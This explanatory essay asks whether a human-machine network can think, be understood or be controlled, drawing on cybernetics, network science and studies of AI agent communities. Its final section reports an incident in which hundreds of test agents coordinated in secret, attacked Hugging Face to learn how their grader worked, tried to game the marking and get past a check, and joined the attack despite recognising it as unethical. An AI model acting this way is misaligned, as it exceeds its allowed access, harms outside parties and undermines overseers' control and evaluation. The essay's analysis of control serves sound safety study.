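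The high marks for rigour also call for caution, because a paper can look careful and still be wrong. Agents that judged one another's work from the text alone overlooked errors in the code. The journal's reviewers also ran the code and found flaws that reading had missed. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, adds that checking important criticisms against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. If reading alone gives the wrong result about half the time, a community that only reads and comments can reach wrong conclusions however much its members talk.

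People still chose the broad themes and the models, supplied the computing power and set the budgets. The agents chose the specific hypotheses, designed the experiments and analysed the results. Afterwards, people had to go through the papers to decide which findings deserved attention. The laboratories themselves reported how much they had intervened, and nobody has fully checked those reports. All the research was computational, so no agent had to run a physical laboratory.

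The experiment shows that agents can keep up a division of labour and some habits of self-correction for twelve weeks. But it doesn't show that the community was cleverer than its members, because the judges compared the agents with people and not with identical agents working alone. Each agent sent only about ten messages in that time, and many of their papers might have turned out much the same if they had worked alone. The best evidence that the group added something is the errors that one agent found in another's work, but an agent might have found its own errors if told to run the code again.

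### Measuring what only the combination tells

One way to test whether a group is more than its members is to measure synergy, the information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. A simple example is a staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule called "exclusive or".

| Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch | Light |
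|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Somebody who sees only one switch learns nothing about the light, because it is on in one of the two possible cases and off in the other. Somebody who sees both switches knows whether the light is on. Each switch alone therefore provides 0 bits of information about the light, and the pair provides 1 bit, all of it synergy.

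The opposite is redundancy. If two switches always move together and the light follows them, either switch provides the full bit and the other adds nothing. De Marzo's agents become redundant in this way once all 1,000 have chosen k. Anyone who knows that they agree can ask one agent and learn what the other 999 chose.

Ara's basketball scores are closer to the staircase. An agent needs to know both that she plays 40 games a year and that she scores 21 points a game to work out her total. The 11 correct answers on Moltbook therefore used information that no single comment contained. In each case, though, one agent read the comments and did the reasoning.

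Christoph Riedl, who led the large 2021 analysis of human groups, proposed in 2025 that researchers look for synergy in groups of language models. Roughly, such a test records what each agent does at one moment and checks how well the records predict what the group does next, first separately and then together. If the combined records predict much more than the separate ones, the group's behaviour depends on how its members' actions combine. This is a better test of a group than counting its messages, since two agents can exchange many messages without either affecting what the other does.

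However, a system can have synergy without being intelligent. The staircase light has the most synergy two switches can have, but it doesn't solve any problem. A majority vote has some synergy too. If three people vote yes or no at random, each vote alone provides about 0.19 bits of information about the result. These add up to about 0.57 bits, but knowing all three votes together provides one full bit. So researchers who find synergy in a group still need to check whether it helps the group do something well.

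### Why numbers were not enough

Moltbook had over a hundred times as many active agents as the alphaXiv community but showed much less sign of working together. Its agents were capable, since they nearly always solved the split problems when they tried. They also had a lasting record, because old posts stay on the site for anyone to read. But an agent on Moltbook loses nothing by ignoring the others, since it can post just as well without ever reading a reply.

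In the more successful groups, agents had a reason to use one another's work. SwarmWorld agents could build on existing technology. In Economy of Minds, agents earned money for useful contributions and spent it on later turns. The alphaXiv agents had programs to borrow and flawed results to correct, and they did best when reviewers ran the code instead of only commenting on the text. A shared task gives agents a reason to read one another's work, and a record they can run or build on makes it harder to reply with only praise.

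This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. They used different models and tasks, and some compared the group with people, others with a single system or with isolated agents. A cleaner test would give one population of agents the same problems under several conditions, adding one at a time a shared task, a usable record and a reward for building on others' work. Researchers would also need to give isolated copies of the agents the same total computing time, because a group of 900 has 900 chances to find a good answer even if its members never communicate.

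Moltbook has far fewer members than Russell's ten billion units, but adding more agents of this kind seems unlikely to make it intelligent as a whole, because agents that never read each other's posts remain separate no matter how many there are.

Even the successful groups pursued goals that people had set. SwarmWorld's agents took up specialised roles without being told to, and the alphaXiv agents chose their own hypotheses, but no one tested whether either group would keep pursuing an aim that none of its members or designers had. These groups are evidence that a society of agents can be intelligent in some respects, but whether it can be an agent in its own right remains open.

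## Whether anyone can understand the whole network

Kelly's second claim, that people can't understand the network they belong to, could be true whether or not the network is an agent. People might be unable to understand it for four reasons. The network may have too many states for anyone to work through. There may be no place from which anyone can see all of it. Some of its parts, such as trained AI models, may be impossible to interpret, even for the people who built them. And the network may change while people are studying it.

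### Too many states to list

A system of 300 on-off switches is tiny compared with a telephone exchange. But each added switch doubles the number of possible states, so the system has 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store a description of one state, all of them together could store about one state in 20 billion.

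Having many parts doesn't always make a system hard to understand. If each switch controls its own lamp, somebody who understands one switch understands all 300. Even when the parts affect one another, there may be a shortcut. For example, we can work out where a clock's minute hand will be in a million minutes without watching it. Dividing a million by 60 leaves a remainder of 40, so the hand will be 40 minutes further round.

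Some processes seem to be computationally irreducible, which means that even someone who knows every rule and starting value can learn the outcome only by running the process step by step. A faster computer could run such a process ahead of time, but the world's network already includes most of the world's fast computers, so a spare machine big enough to simulate all of it is unlikely to exist.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that irreducibility is why complex systems are so hard to understand. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) replied that people rarely need to know every detail. They worked with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of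 its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules.

Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. The resulting patterns can look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained this system, which means that they described it by fewer, larger-scale quantities. They put the cells into groups of three, counted a group as 1 only if all its cells were 1, and looked only at every third step. A block of nine 1s surrounded by 0s develops like this:

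| Step | Cells | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The groups follow a much simpler rule, number 128, under which a group stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A run of 101 solid groups loses one at each end each round, so one will be left after 50 rounds. Anyone who cares only about solid groups can work this out by subtraction and ignore the cells around them.

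Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16 for a fundamental reason or because the search needed more computing power.

The result is a weaker answer to Wolfram than it seems, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110, which can imitate any computer, was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof. The one predictable description they found for rule 110 amounts to saying that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row. This is true but not very useful, so *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) overstates the finding by describing rule 110 as a much simpler, predictable system at the coarse level.

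Israeli and Goldenfeld also built a better example by giving each cell a letter as well as a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. Nobody can predict the letters without running the system, but the digits are easy to predict. An irreducible system can therefore be predictable in some respects, though perhaps not the ones people care about.

According to *Prediction* (2010), the air in an office contains about 10^25 molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A heating engineer can usually ignore the individual molecules and still predict the temperature.

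### Predicting calls without knowing the callers

Telephone engineers have had a good coarse description of their network since 1917, when the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published a formula for how often callers will find every line busy. An engineer can use it without knowing who calls whom. The formula requires only the number of lines and the load, which is the average number of calls that would be in progress if there were always a free line. If 40 calls arrive in an hour and last three minutes on average, the load is 40 × 3 ÷ 60 = 2.

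An exchange with three lines can have zero, one, two or three of them busy. Over a long period, the number of busy lines must rise from one to two as often as it falls from two to one, and the same is true of the other steps. Calls arrive at the same rate however many lines are busy, but they end twice as fast when two lines are busy as when one is, and three times as fast when three are. So the time the exchange spends with n lines busy is the time it spends with n − 1 busy, multiplied by the load and divided by n.

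| Busy lines | Relative time | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 1 × 2/1 = 2 | 31.6% |
| 2 | 2 × 2/2 = 2 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 | 21.1% |

A call fails if it arrives when all three lines are busy, so about 21% of calls fail. For *n* lines and a load of *A*, the share that fails is

(*A*ⁿ/*n*!) ÷ (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ⁿ/*n*!)

This reduces a huge number of possible patterns of conversation to four states, but it relies on callers acting independently, calling at a steady average rate, and giving up instead of redialling when they hear a busy signal.

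Such assumptions can fail without warning. Isenberg describes local exchanges that served up to 10,000 telephones but could handle perhaps a tenth of them at once. This was enough until Rolling Stones tickets went on sale, or until people began making much longer calls to internet providers. If the average call in the example grows from three minutes to twelve, the load rises to 8 and about 68% of calls fail. The formula is still correct for the new load, but an engineer can't use it to predict when people will change their habits.

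### The view from inside

If a network includes everyone, nobody can study it from outside the way an engineer can study an exchange. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995), the nearest thing to a proof of Kelly's claim, shows that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This is true whether or not the system obeys quantum mechanics or is affected by chance.

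Two switches are enough to show the problem. Suppose switch A observes switch B by copying its state. The pair has four possible states. In two of them the switches match, and in the other two A's copy is wrong, perhaps because B has just changed. A can only be on or off, so its state can't show whether the copy is right. A third switch could check A, but then the system would have eight states and the two observing switches would have only four between them.

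The limit is real but modest. The theorem, as stated in *Restrictions on Information Transfer in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse*, guarantees that there is at least one pair of states that an observer inside the system can't tell apart. Two such states of the network might differ only in the battery level of one unused telephone. The theorem also concerns present states, so it doesn't stop people from working out what the network did yesterday. And it applies to any system that contains an observer, such as a motorway with a driver on it, whether or not the system is a mind.

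A related argument is that a complete model of the network would have to include itself. This is a problem for perfect models, but a coarse model can omit itself without much loss unless it greatly affects what it describes. A perfect map of England, spread out on a table in England, would have to show the map on the table, another map on that map, and so on for ever. But on a map one metre wide at a scale of one to a million, the map itself would be a dot a thousandth of a millimetre across, which a printer would leave out.

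People inside a network don't need to look at every part of it either, because they can work out the state of some parts by watching others. Suppose a tenth of the water in an upper tank flows into a lower tank each minute. Someone who sees the lower tank gaining 3 litres a minute can work out that the upper tank holds 30 litres. But someone who watches only the upper tank can't tell how full the lower one is.

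Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, use this idea to ask how few parts of a network one has to measure to work out the state of all the others. They draw an arrow from one quantity to another if watching the first over time gives information about the second. In the example, the arrow runs from the lower tank to the upper. They then look for groups in which one can follow arrows from any member to any other. If no arrow enters a group from outside, at least one of its members needs a sensor, because measuring the rest of the network gives no information about the group.

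They applied this rule to the chemical reactions in three kinds of living cell:

| Organism | Chemicals | Sensors needed in principle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 1,668 | 96 | 5.8% |
| Yeast | 1,060 | 99 | 9.3% |
| Human | 2,763 | 293 | 10.6% |

These numbers are surprisingly small, but the method assumes that researchers know the network's wiring and that their measurements are exact. Liu and colleagues expect noise to increase the number of sensors needed. In the tank example, if each reading of the lower tank can be off by a litre, the gain over one minute can be off by two litres and the estimate for the upper tank by 20.

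In *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks* (2017), Haber, Molnar and Motter objected that nobody can tell from the wiring alone whether the states can be estimated in practice. They simulated networks of four weights joined by springs. The rule requires one sensor for these networks, but they could reconstruct the motion only by observing at least two weights. The best two to observe depended on details such as the stiffness of the springs, even when the wiring was the same.

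A human-machine network is much harder to understand than a cell, because nobody has equations that predict what people will do next. Even if monitoring 5% of its members were enough, that would mean monitoring a few hundred million people.

But people often don't need to know the state of everything. In *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) developed a method for reconstructing only the quantities somebody needs. In one example, a network has ten variables and two sensors. Estimating everything requires tracking the eight unmeasured variables, but estimating one chosen variable requires tracking only two. They used the method to detect false measurements during cyber-attacks on power grids, and to estimate how common an infection is in places with little testing from data in places with more. The method needs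 a reasonable model of the network, but it can work even when the available sensors are not enough to determine the whole state.

### Parts that nobody can read

Today's networks include AI models that their own developers can't explain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*).

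George Dyson thinks this is unavoidable. In *The Third Law* (2019), he states that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. If he is right, a network that could think would have to be beyond understanding, so Kelly's second claim follows from the first.

Dyson calls this conjecture a law, but he gives no proof, and he doesn't define "simple", "understand" or "intelligently" precisely enough for anyone to construct one. On some definitions it is false. A program can play good chess by trying every sequence of moves to a certain depth and counting the pieces left at the end, and a student can understand the method in an afternoon. A defender of the law might say that this isn't real intelligence, but if people stop calling a system intelligent as soon as they understand it, the law is true only by definition. A better objection is that someone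 can understand the program without understanding a particular move, which may depend on millions of positions. But anyone who makes this objection weakens the law by conceding that people can understand how an intelligent system works.

Dyson also borrows a law from the mathematician John von Neumann, that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. But incomplete models can still be useful, as when a doctor treats a fever without a complete model of the patient.

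Dyson is more convincing when he says his law has a loophole, because people can build something without understanding it. They build language models this way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares researchers who train a model to a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. Kelly also used a tomato plant as an example of something people can manage without fully understanding it.

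A finished model is easy to observe. Researchers can read the values of all its parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted, and record the activity of every component as the model responds to a prompt. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each nerve cell. By Liu and colleagues' standard, nothing is left to reconstruct. But observing a system completely is not enough to understand it, because researchers can't explain the model or predict how it will respond to a new prompt from these numbers alone.

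Researchers have also found partial explanations by altering the numbers and seeing what changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns that correspond to what a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic calls this set the J-space. Once the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall France's capital, currency or continent. When researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it lost its higher-order reasoning but still conversed normally. Most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these readable patterns.

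Other findings have held up less well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's account of the field, reports that methods that worked on simplified models failed on real ones, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results. A pattern that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

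Nobody knows how far this research can go. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. But they also say the research depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This conjecture is roughly the opposite of Dyson's law, and neither has been proven.

A group of opaque parts can be easier to predict than any one of them. De Marzo and colleagues could predict from the majority force whether a group of agents would agree, without looking inside any of them. Erlang did much the same with people, who are also opaque. This approach suits questions about averages, but it is much less useful when the outcome depends on one particular agent, such as a program that has access to a company's bank account and might misuse it.

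### A network that changes while people study it

One of Dyson's examples is a live map of road traffic, which drivers can see in return for reporting their own speed and position. Drivers use the map to choose their routes, so it soon begins to control the traffic as well as describe it.

Suppose two roads lead into a city, and each takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Of 1,000 drivers, 800 take the northern road. A traffic map correctly shows 28 minutes for the northern road and 22 for the southern one. If 600 drivers trust the map and switch to the southern road, the times are reversed and those drivers end up on the slower road.

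A careful forecaster would look for a forecast that stays true after publication. In this case, a forecast of 500 cars and 25 minutes on each road would stay true because it gives nobody a reason to switch. But the forecaster has to know how drivers will react, and other networks may have no such stable forecast or may never settle on it. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, describes the general difficulty that observers inside a system have to interact with what they inspect, and the interaction changes both.

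Networks also change for reasons unrelated to being studied. New software soon replaces the versions researchers have studied, including the models De Marzo and colleagues tested. Companies can keep copies of old models, but a copy doesn't include the messages the model was receiving from the rest of the network at the time.

Coarse descriptions tend to last longer than detailed ones. A wiring diagram of a telephone exchange from 1917 now interests mainly historians. Erlang's formula still works wherever calls arrive and end as he assumed, because it depends on what the callers do and hardly at all on the equipment.

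### Neurons and neuroscientists

These obstacles could arise even if the network were not a mind, but the reason Kelly gives for why it would be hard to understand, in the passage that Elon University reproduces, depends on its being one. Unlike nerve cells, though, people can record what their network does, build models of it and divide up the work, as the Bellcore researchers and the panel on the Iberian blackout did.

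The comparison with nerve cells even counts against Kelly if we take it further. No single cell in a neuroscientist's brain understands anything, but the cells together have let neuroscientists learn a good deal about brains. By the same reasoning, people together could partly understand the network even if no one person does.

Kelly might answer that understanding spread over dozens of specialists and their computers belongs to the network, not to any human being. This is a minor concern as long as the person who has to act on a conclusion can check its important parts, but it would become a serious one if the chain of specialists and programs grew so long that nobody could tell whether the conclusion was right.

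Dividing the work also has a drawback, because a network's worst surprises often come from the connections between its parts. If 100 specialists each study one part, there are 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and no specialist is assigned to study any of those pairs. The Lake Peigneur accident began at such a connection, between a drilling rig and a mine.

### Complete and sufficient understanding

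Complete understanding of the network would mean knowing the present state of every part and being able to work out everything the network will do next. Breuer's theorem rules this out for any observer inside the network, and the number of states would probably make it impossible in practice for anyone outside. Some predictions don't require such complete understanding. For example, people can predict when a glass of water will freeze without knowing the state of every molecule.

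A more useful standard of understanding is whether people can answer a particular question about the network accurately enough, and in time, to act on the answer. By this standard, engineers understood the telephone network well enough to decide how many lines to build, but not well enough to prevent its failure in 1990.

Kelly asks what the global mind would be thinking. To answer, people would need a coarse description of the network whose quantities corresponded to its thoughts. If such a mind existed, people would have some reason to hope for such a description, since a person's thoughts seem to be large-scale patterns compared with the firing of single nerve cells. But Israeli and Goldenfeld's procedure can only check a proposed description, and they had to find theirs by trial and error, for rules that fit on one line. Nobody has a tested description of this kind for the internet. This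 is a good reason to think people wouldn't understand a global mind now, but it is far from proof that they never could.

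## Whether a network can be controlled without being understood

Kelly apparently assumes that people can't control what they don't understand. A household fuse is a small counterexample. When the current gets too high, a wire in the fuse melts and stops the current, even if the householder never finds out which appliance was at fault.

To control something here means to keep its outcomes within limits that somebody has chosen. This is different from predicting it, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't postpone it. Control is also different from ownership, because a haulage company still owns a lorry that it can't stop when the brakes fail.

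A network is harder to control when its behavior must stay within narrower limits. Keeping a room between 15 and 25 degrees takes much less equipment than keeping it at exactly 20. Anyone who claims a network is out of control should therefore say which limits it is crossing.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used a table game to work out a minimum requirement for control. One player picks a row of the table, which represents a disturbance. The other player, the regulator, sees this choice and responds by picking a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

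| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

No letter appears twice in the same column, so each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance. With two responses, the regulator can get the same outcome for at most two disturbances, so eight disturbances produce at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 outcomes. The regulator can reach this minimum by answering odd-numbered disturbances with A and even-numbered ones with B, which produces only a, c, e and g.

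The general rule, which Ashby called the law of requisite variety, is that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel. If four outcomes are too many, there are two ways to reduce the number.

| Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

The regulator can acquire more responses, or somebody can prevent some of the disturbances. More responses usually require more knowledge, because a regulator with eight responses has to tell eight disturbances apart to choose the right one. With two responses, it only has to tell whether the number is odd or even.

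*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), a later paper by Ashby and Roger Conant, proves roughly that the simplest of the best regulators responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and it calls such a regulator a "model". The odd-or-even rule is a model in this sense, and someone could follow it without knowing what any of the disturbances were. The paper therefore supports Kelly less than its title suggests.

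The law also has an exception when one response works the same way against several disturbances, as a roof does against rain, snow and hail. A controller who finds such a response needs far fewer responses than the table suggests.

### Halts and limits on connection

A trading halt is an example of the second solution. While trading is stopped, no order can move the price, whatever the traders had planned. The exchange that interrupted the crash of 2010 with a five-second pause didn't need to know what had caused the crash.

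Limits on connection work much the same way. Fifty agents that can all message one another form 1,225 pairs, and dividing them into ten separate groups of five reduces that to 100. Whoever divides them doesn't have to know what the agents would have said.

Such limits can also stop a cascade. Suppose each failure causes an average of 1.5 more, so that failures multiply. Removing half the links might reduce that average to 0.75, and a single failure would then lead to about four in total, including the first. An engineer could do this knowing only the average, without being able to explain any particular failure.

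But these methods require some understanding of the network. Their designers have to know at least whether a response will make a problem better or worse. In the Iberian blackout, for example, cutting off customers tended to raise a voltage that was already too high.

Crude limits also block useful activity, because the links that make a group intelligent are often the same ones that let problems spread. A trading halt stops honest trades as well as panicked ones, and the agents on alphaXiv could catch one another's errors only because they could communicate.

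A fuse also has the advantage that electric current can't devise a way round it. If an agent can devise a way round a limit, it effectively adds a row to Ashby's table, and the designer may not have a response for it.

### Steering a network from a few points

A more ambitious controller might want to be able to move a network into any chosen state, rather than just keep it out of bad ones. In *Controllability of Complex Networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how many nodes such a controller would have to drive with separate outside signals. They assumed that each node's state changes in proportion to the signals it receives along its links.

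Their method finds the largest set of links in which no two share a start node or an end node. The number of nodes to drive is the total number of nodes minus the number of links in this set, or one if the difference is zero.

| Network of four nodes | Links | Links in the largest set | Nodes to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A to B, B to C, C to D | 3 | 1 |
| Star | A to B, A to C, A to D | 1 | 3 |

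In the chain, a controller can steer every node by driving only A. In the star, driving A moves B, C and D together in fixed proportions, so the controller can't raise B while lowering C without driving more nodes directly.

The star network helps explain one of their stranger findings, that the nodes one has to control directly tend not to be hubs. A hub sends all its neighbours the same signal. Liu and colleagues calculated that steering some gene networks would require separate signals to about 80% of the nodes, while several social networks would require far fewer.

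Noah Cowan and colleagues replied in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (2012) that these numbers depend on ignoring how each node changes by itself, as when a hot object cools or a person forgets. If nodes do this at different rates, a single signal that varies over time can in principle be enough to control the network, although it may have to enter at several places.

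In a small example, node A passes every push on to B and C. Between pushes, B loses half its level and C keeps all of its own. To raise C to 1 and leave B at 0, the controller pushes A by 2 and then by −1.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After a push of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After B has lost half | 1 | 2 |
| After a push of −1 | 0 | 1 |

The controller brought B and C to different values with one signal, which worked because B loses some of its value between pushes. But if B lost only 1% between pushes, the controller would have to push by 100 and then by −99 to get the same result. C would reach 100 on its way from 0 to 1, and if C were the voltage on a power line, that would destroy the equipment.

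Jie Sun and Adilson Motter described this kind of problem for larger networks in *Controllability Transition and Nonlocality in Network Control* (2013). The path to a nearby state could be very long, and calculations often failed to find a workable signal unless the controller drove many more nodes than the theoretical minimum. So a network may be controllable in theory but require more effort or precision than anyone can manage.

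None of this rules out ordinary control like that of Kelly's shepherd. The calculations also assume a known wiring diagram and simple equations, which nobody has for a network that includes people.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't find out until a week after the attack ended.

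OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them to investigate and could remove confidential material from their report.

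The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents were looking for a general way to make the automatic marking system pass them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. They spent much of this effort trying to get past a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

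OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues give these dates for what each company knew and did:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, staff find agents in an earlier run of the test using a message board, but advise that stopping the run isn't necessary | |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take a compromised system offline; testing resumes on 7 July | |
| 11–13 July | Doesn't know that its agents are attacking Hugging Face | Comes under attack, and cuts off the agents' access on 13 July |
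| 16 July | | Announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | |
| 19 July | Receives another alert, with no known link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds the link, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain the agents | Learns from OpenAI that its agents may be responsible |
| 21 July | Announces its part in the incident | |

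Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, which are also the most useful part of the story for the question of control. OpenAI owned the agents and the computers they ran on. On 27 June its staff could already have stopped the test, which would have worked against nearly anything the agents were doing, but they lacked a reason to. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for such incidents didn't yet appreciate the significance of the agents' messages. Wiener had warned in 1960 that an off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it.

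Hugging Face, by contrast, controlled something it hardly understood. It cut off the attackers a week before OpenAI told it whose agents they might be. OpenAI also stopped the test and blocked its agents' outside connections 37 days before it published a full explanation.

These responses came after the agents had copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The attack was also already fading by 13 July, because a large share of the agents had stopped running by early on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why these agents stopped, so the end of the attack can't be credited entirely to the companies.

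### One mind, many agents or a tribe

The attack is the closest thing so far to a machine version of Kelly's global mind acting on its own. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose organisation wants a moratorium on AI development, compared AI swarms to a beehive. He said bees all work for the benefit of the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

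Several findings fit this comparison. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to a single coordinator. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, over 90% joined in.

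Other findings fit poorly with the idea that the agents were parts of one mind. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered in time. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

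The agents' sacrifices are also less like a worker bee's than they seem, because every agent had its own test to pass, while a worker bee rarely has offspring of her own to put first. Recruiters often looked for agents with little working time left, or told agents that they had already lost any chance of passing. An agent in that position gives up very little. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own when its turn came, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

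A simpler reading is that many agents had much the same problem. About 95% were copies of one model, and many had the same or similar tasks. If a thousand nearly identical people were stuck on nearly identical exam questions, we wouldn't need a collective mind to explain why they had the same ideas.

Their willingness to help one another also has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that training had also rewarded the model for sharing information through improvised channels, and that the model had learned to do so.

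The psychologist Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, offers a third reading, arguing that the agents behaved as a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without needing leaders or a shared plan. A tribe has common knowledge that its members build by copying peers, imitating those with prestige and preserving what earlier members did.

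The message board had some of these features. The agents developed conventions for claiming work and telling one another to stop. When impersonation became a problem, they began signing messages. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and also began signing messages, so the custom outlasted many of the agents that had started it.

OpenAI's training had encouraged at least some of these behaviours, so Morris overstates his case when he writes that they "emerged spontaneously". He also says that the agents were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community". They did write about being a collective, but a model trained on human writing would probably describe a shared project that way whether or not it had any experiences.

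There is some reason for caution about all three readings, because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to go through most of the records. They warn that the agents may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was.

On Pettit's account, the board may have been a thin group agent for a few days. It had a shared purpose and some rules for keeping its decisions consistent, although members often ignored the rules. It also tried several routes to the same result, which fits the description that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, gave CBS News of a swarm that "changes approach when a door turns out to be locked". But its members wanted that result themselves, so the attack doesn't show that the network had a goal none of them shared.

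Someone who sees a tribe might try to prevent another attack by watching for leaders and stopping customs from passing to newcomers, while someone who sees many copies of a model with the same problem would start with the model and the problem. Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would have taken away much of the reason to cheat. Unlike with people, a correction to the model would reach all its copies at once.

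### Rules inside and limits outside

Teaching such agents what they mustn't do may not be enough to control them. An early report by Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, and had joined anyway.

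Even agents that nearly always follow a rule are hard to rely on in large numbers. Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking an important rule. That may be good enough for one assistant, but in a group of thousands, at least one agent will probably break the rule.

| Agents | Chance that at least one breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
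| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

If the agents can communicate, one agent's lapse may spread to the rest. In July, hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face after one had found a way in and another had confirmed it. An outside limit on communication can keep a lapse from spreading, though it doesn't make any agent better behaved.

Rules and instructions still help. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products. But with 10,000 agents, a fall from 10% to 0.1% would leave about ten that break in. The results are also preliminary and come from the company whose models caused the incident.

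The July attack is evidence that outside limits can fail, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The company now plans several overlapping limits, so that an agent that gets past one may still be stopped by another. If three limits each fail once in a hundred attempts and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if the same flaw weakens all of them, the second and third may add almost no protection. A capable agent will also try the limits in whatever order suits it, and can share what it learns.

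The experts CBS News interviewed disagreed about how worrying this is. Lee is confident that people can keep control if they examine who has access to the technology and what those people are doing with it, and set rules. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND said that the agents' capabilities already exceed people's ability to monitor, supervise and evaluate them.

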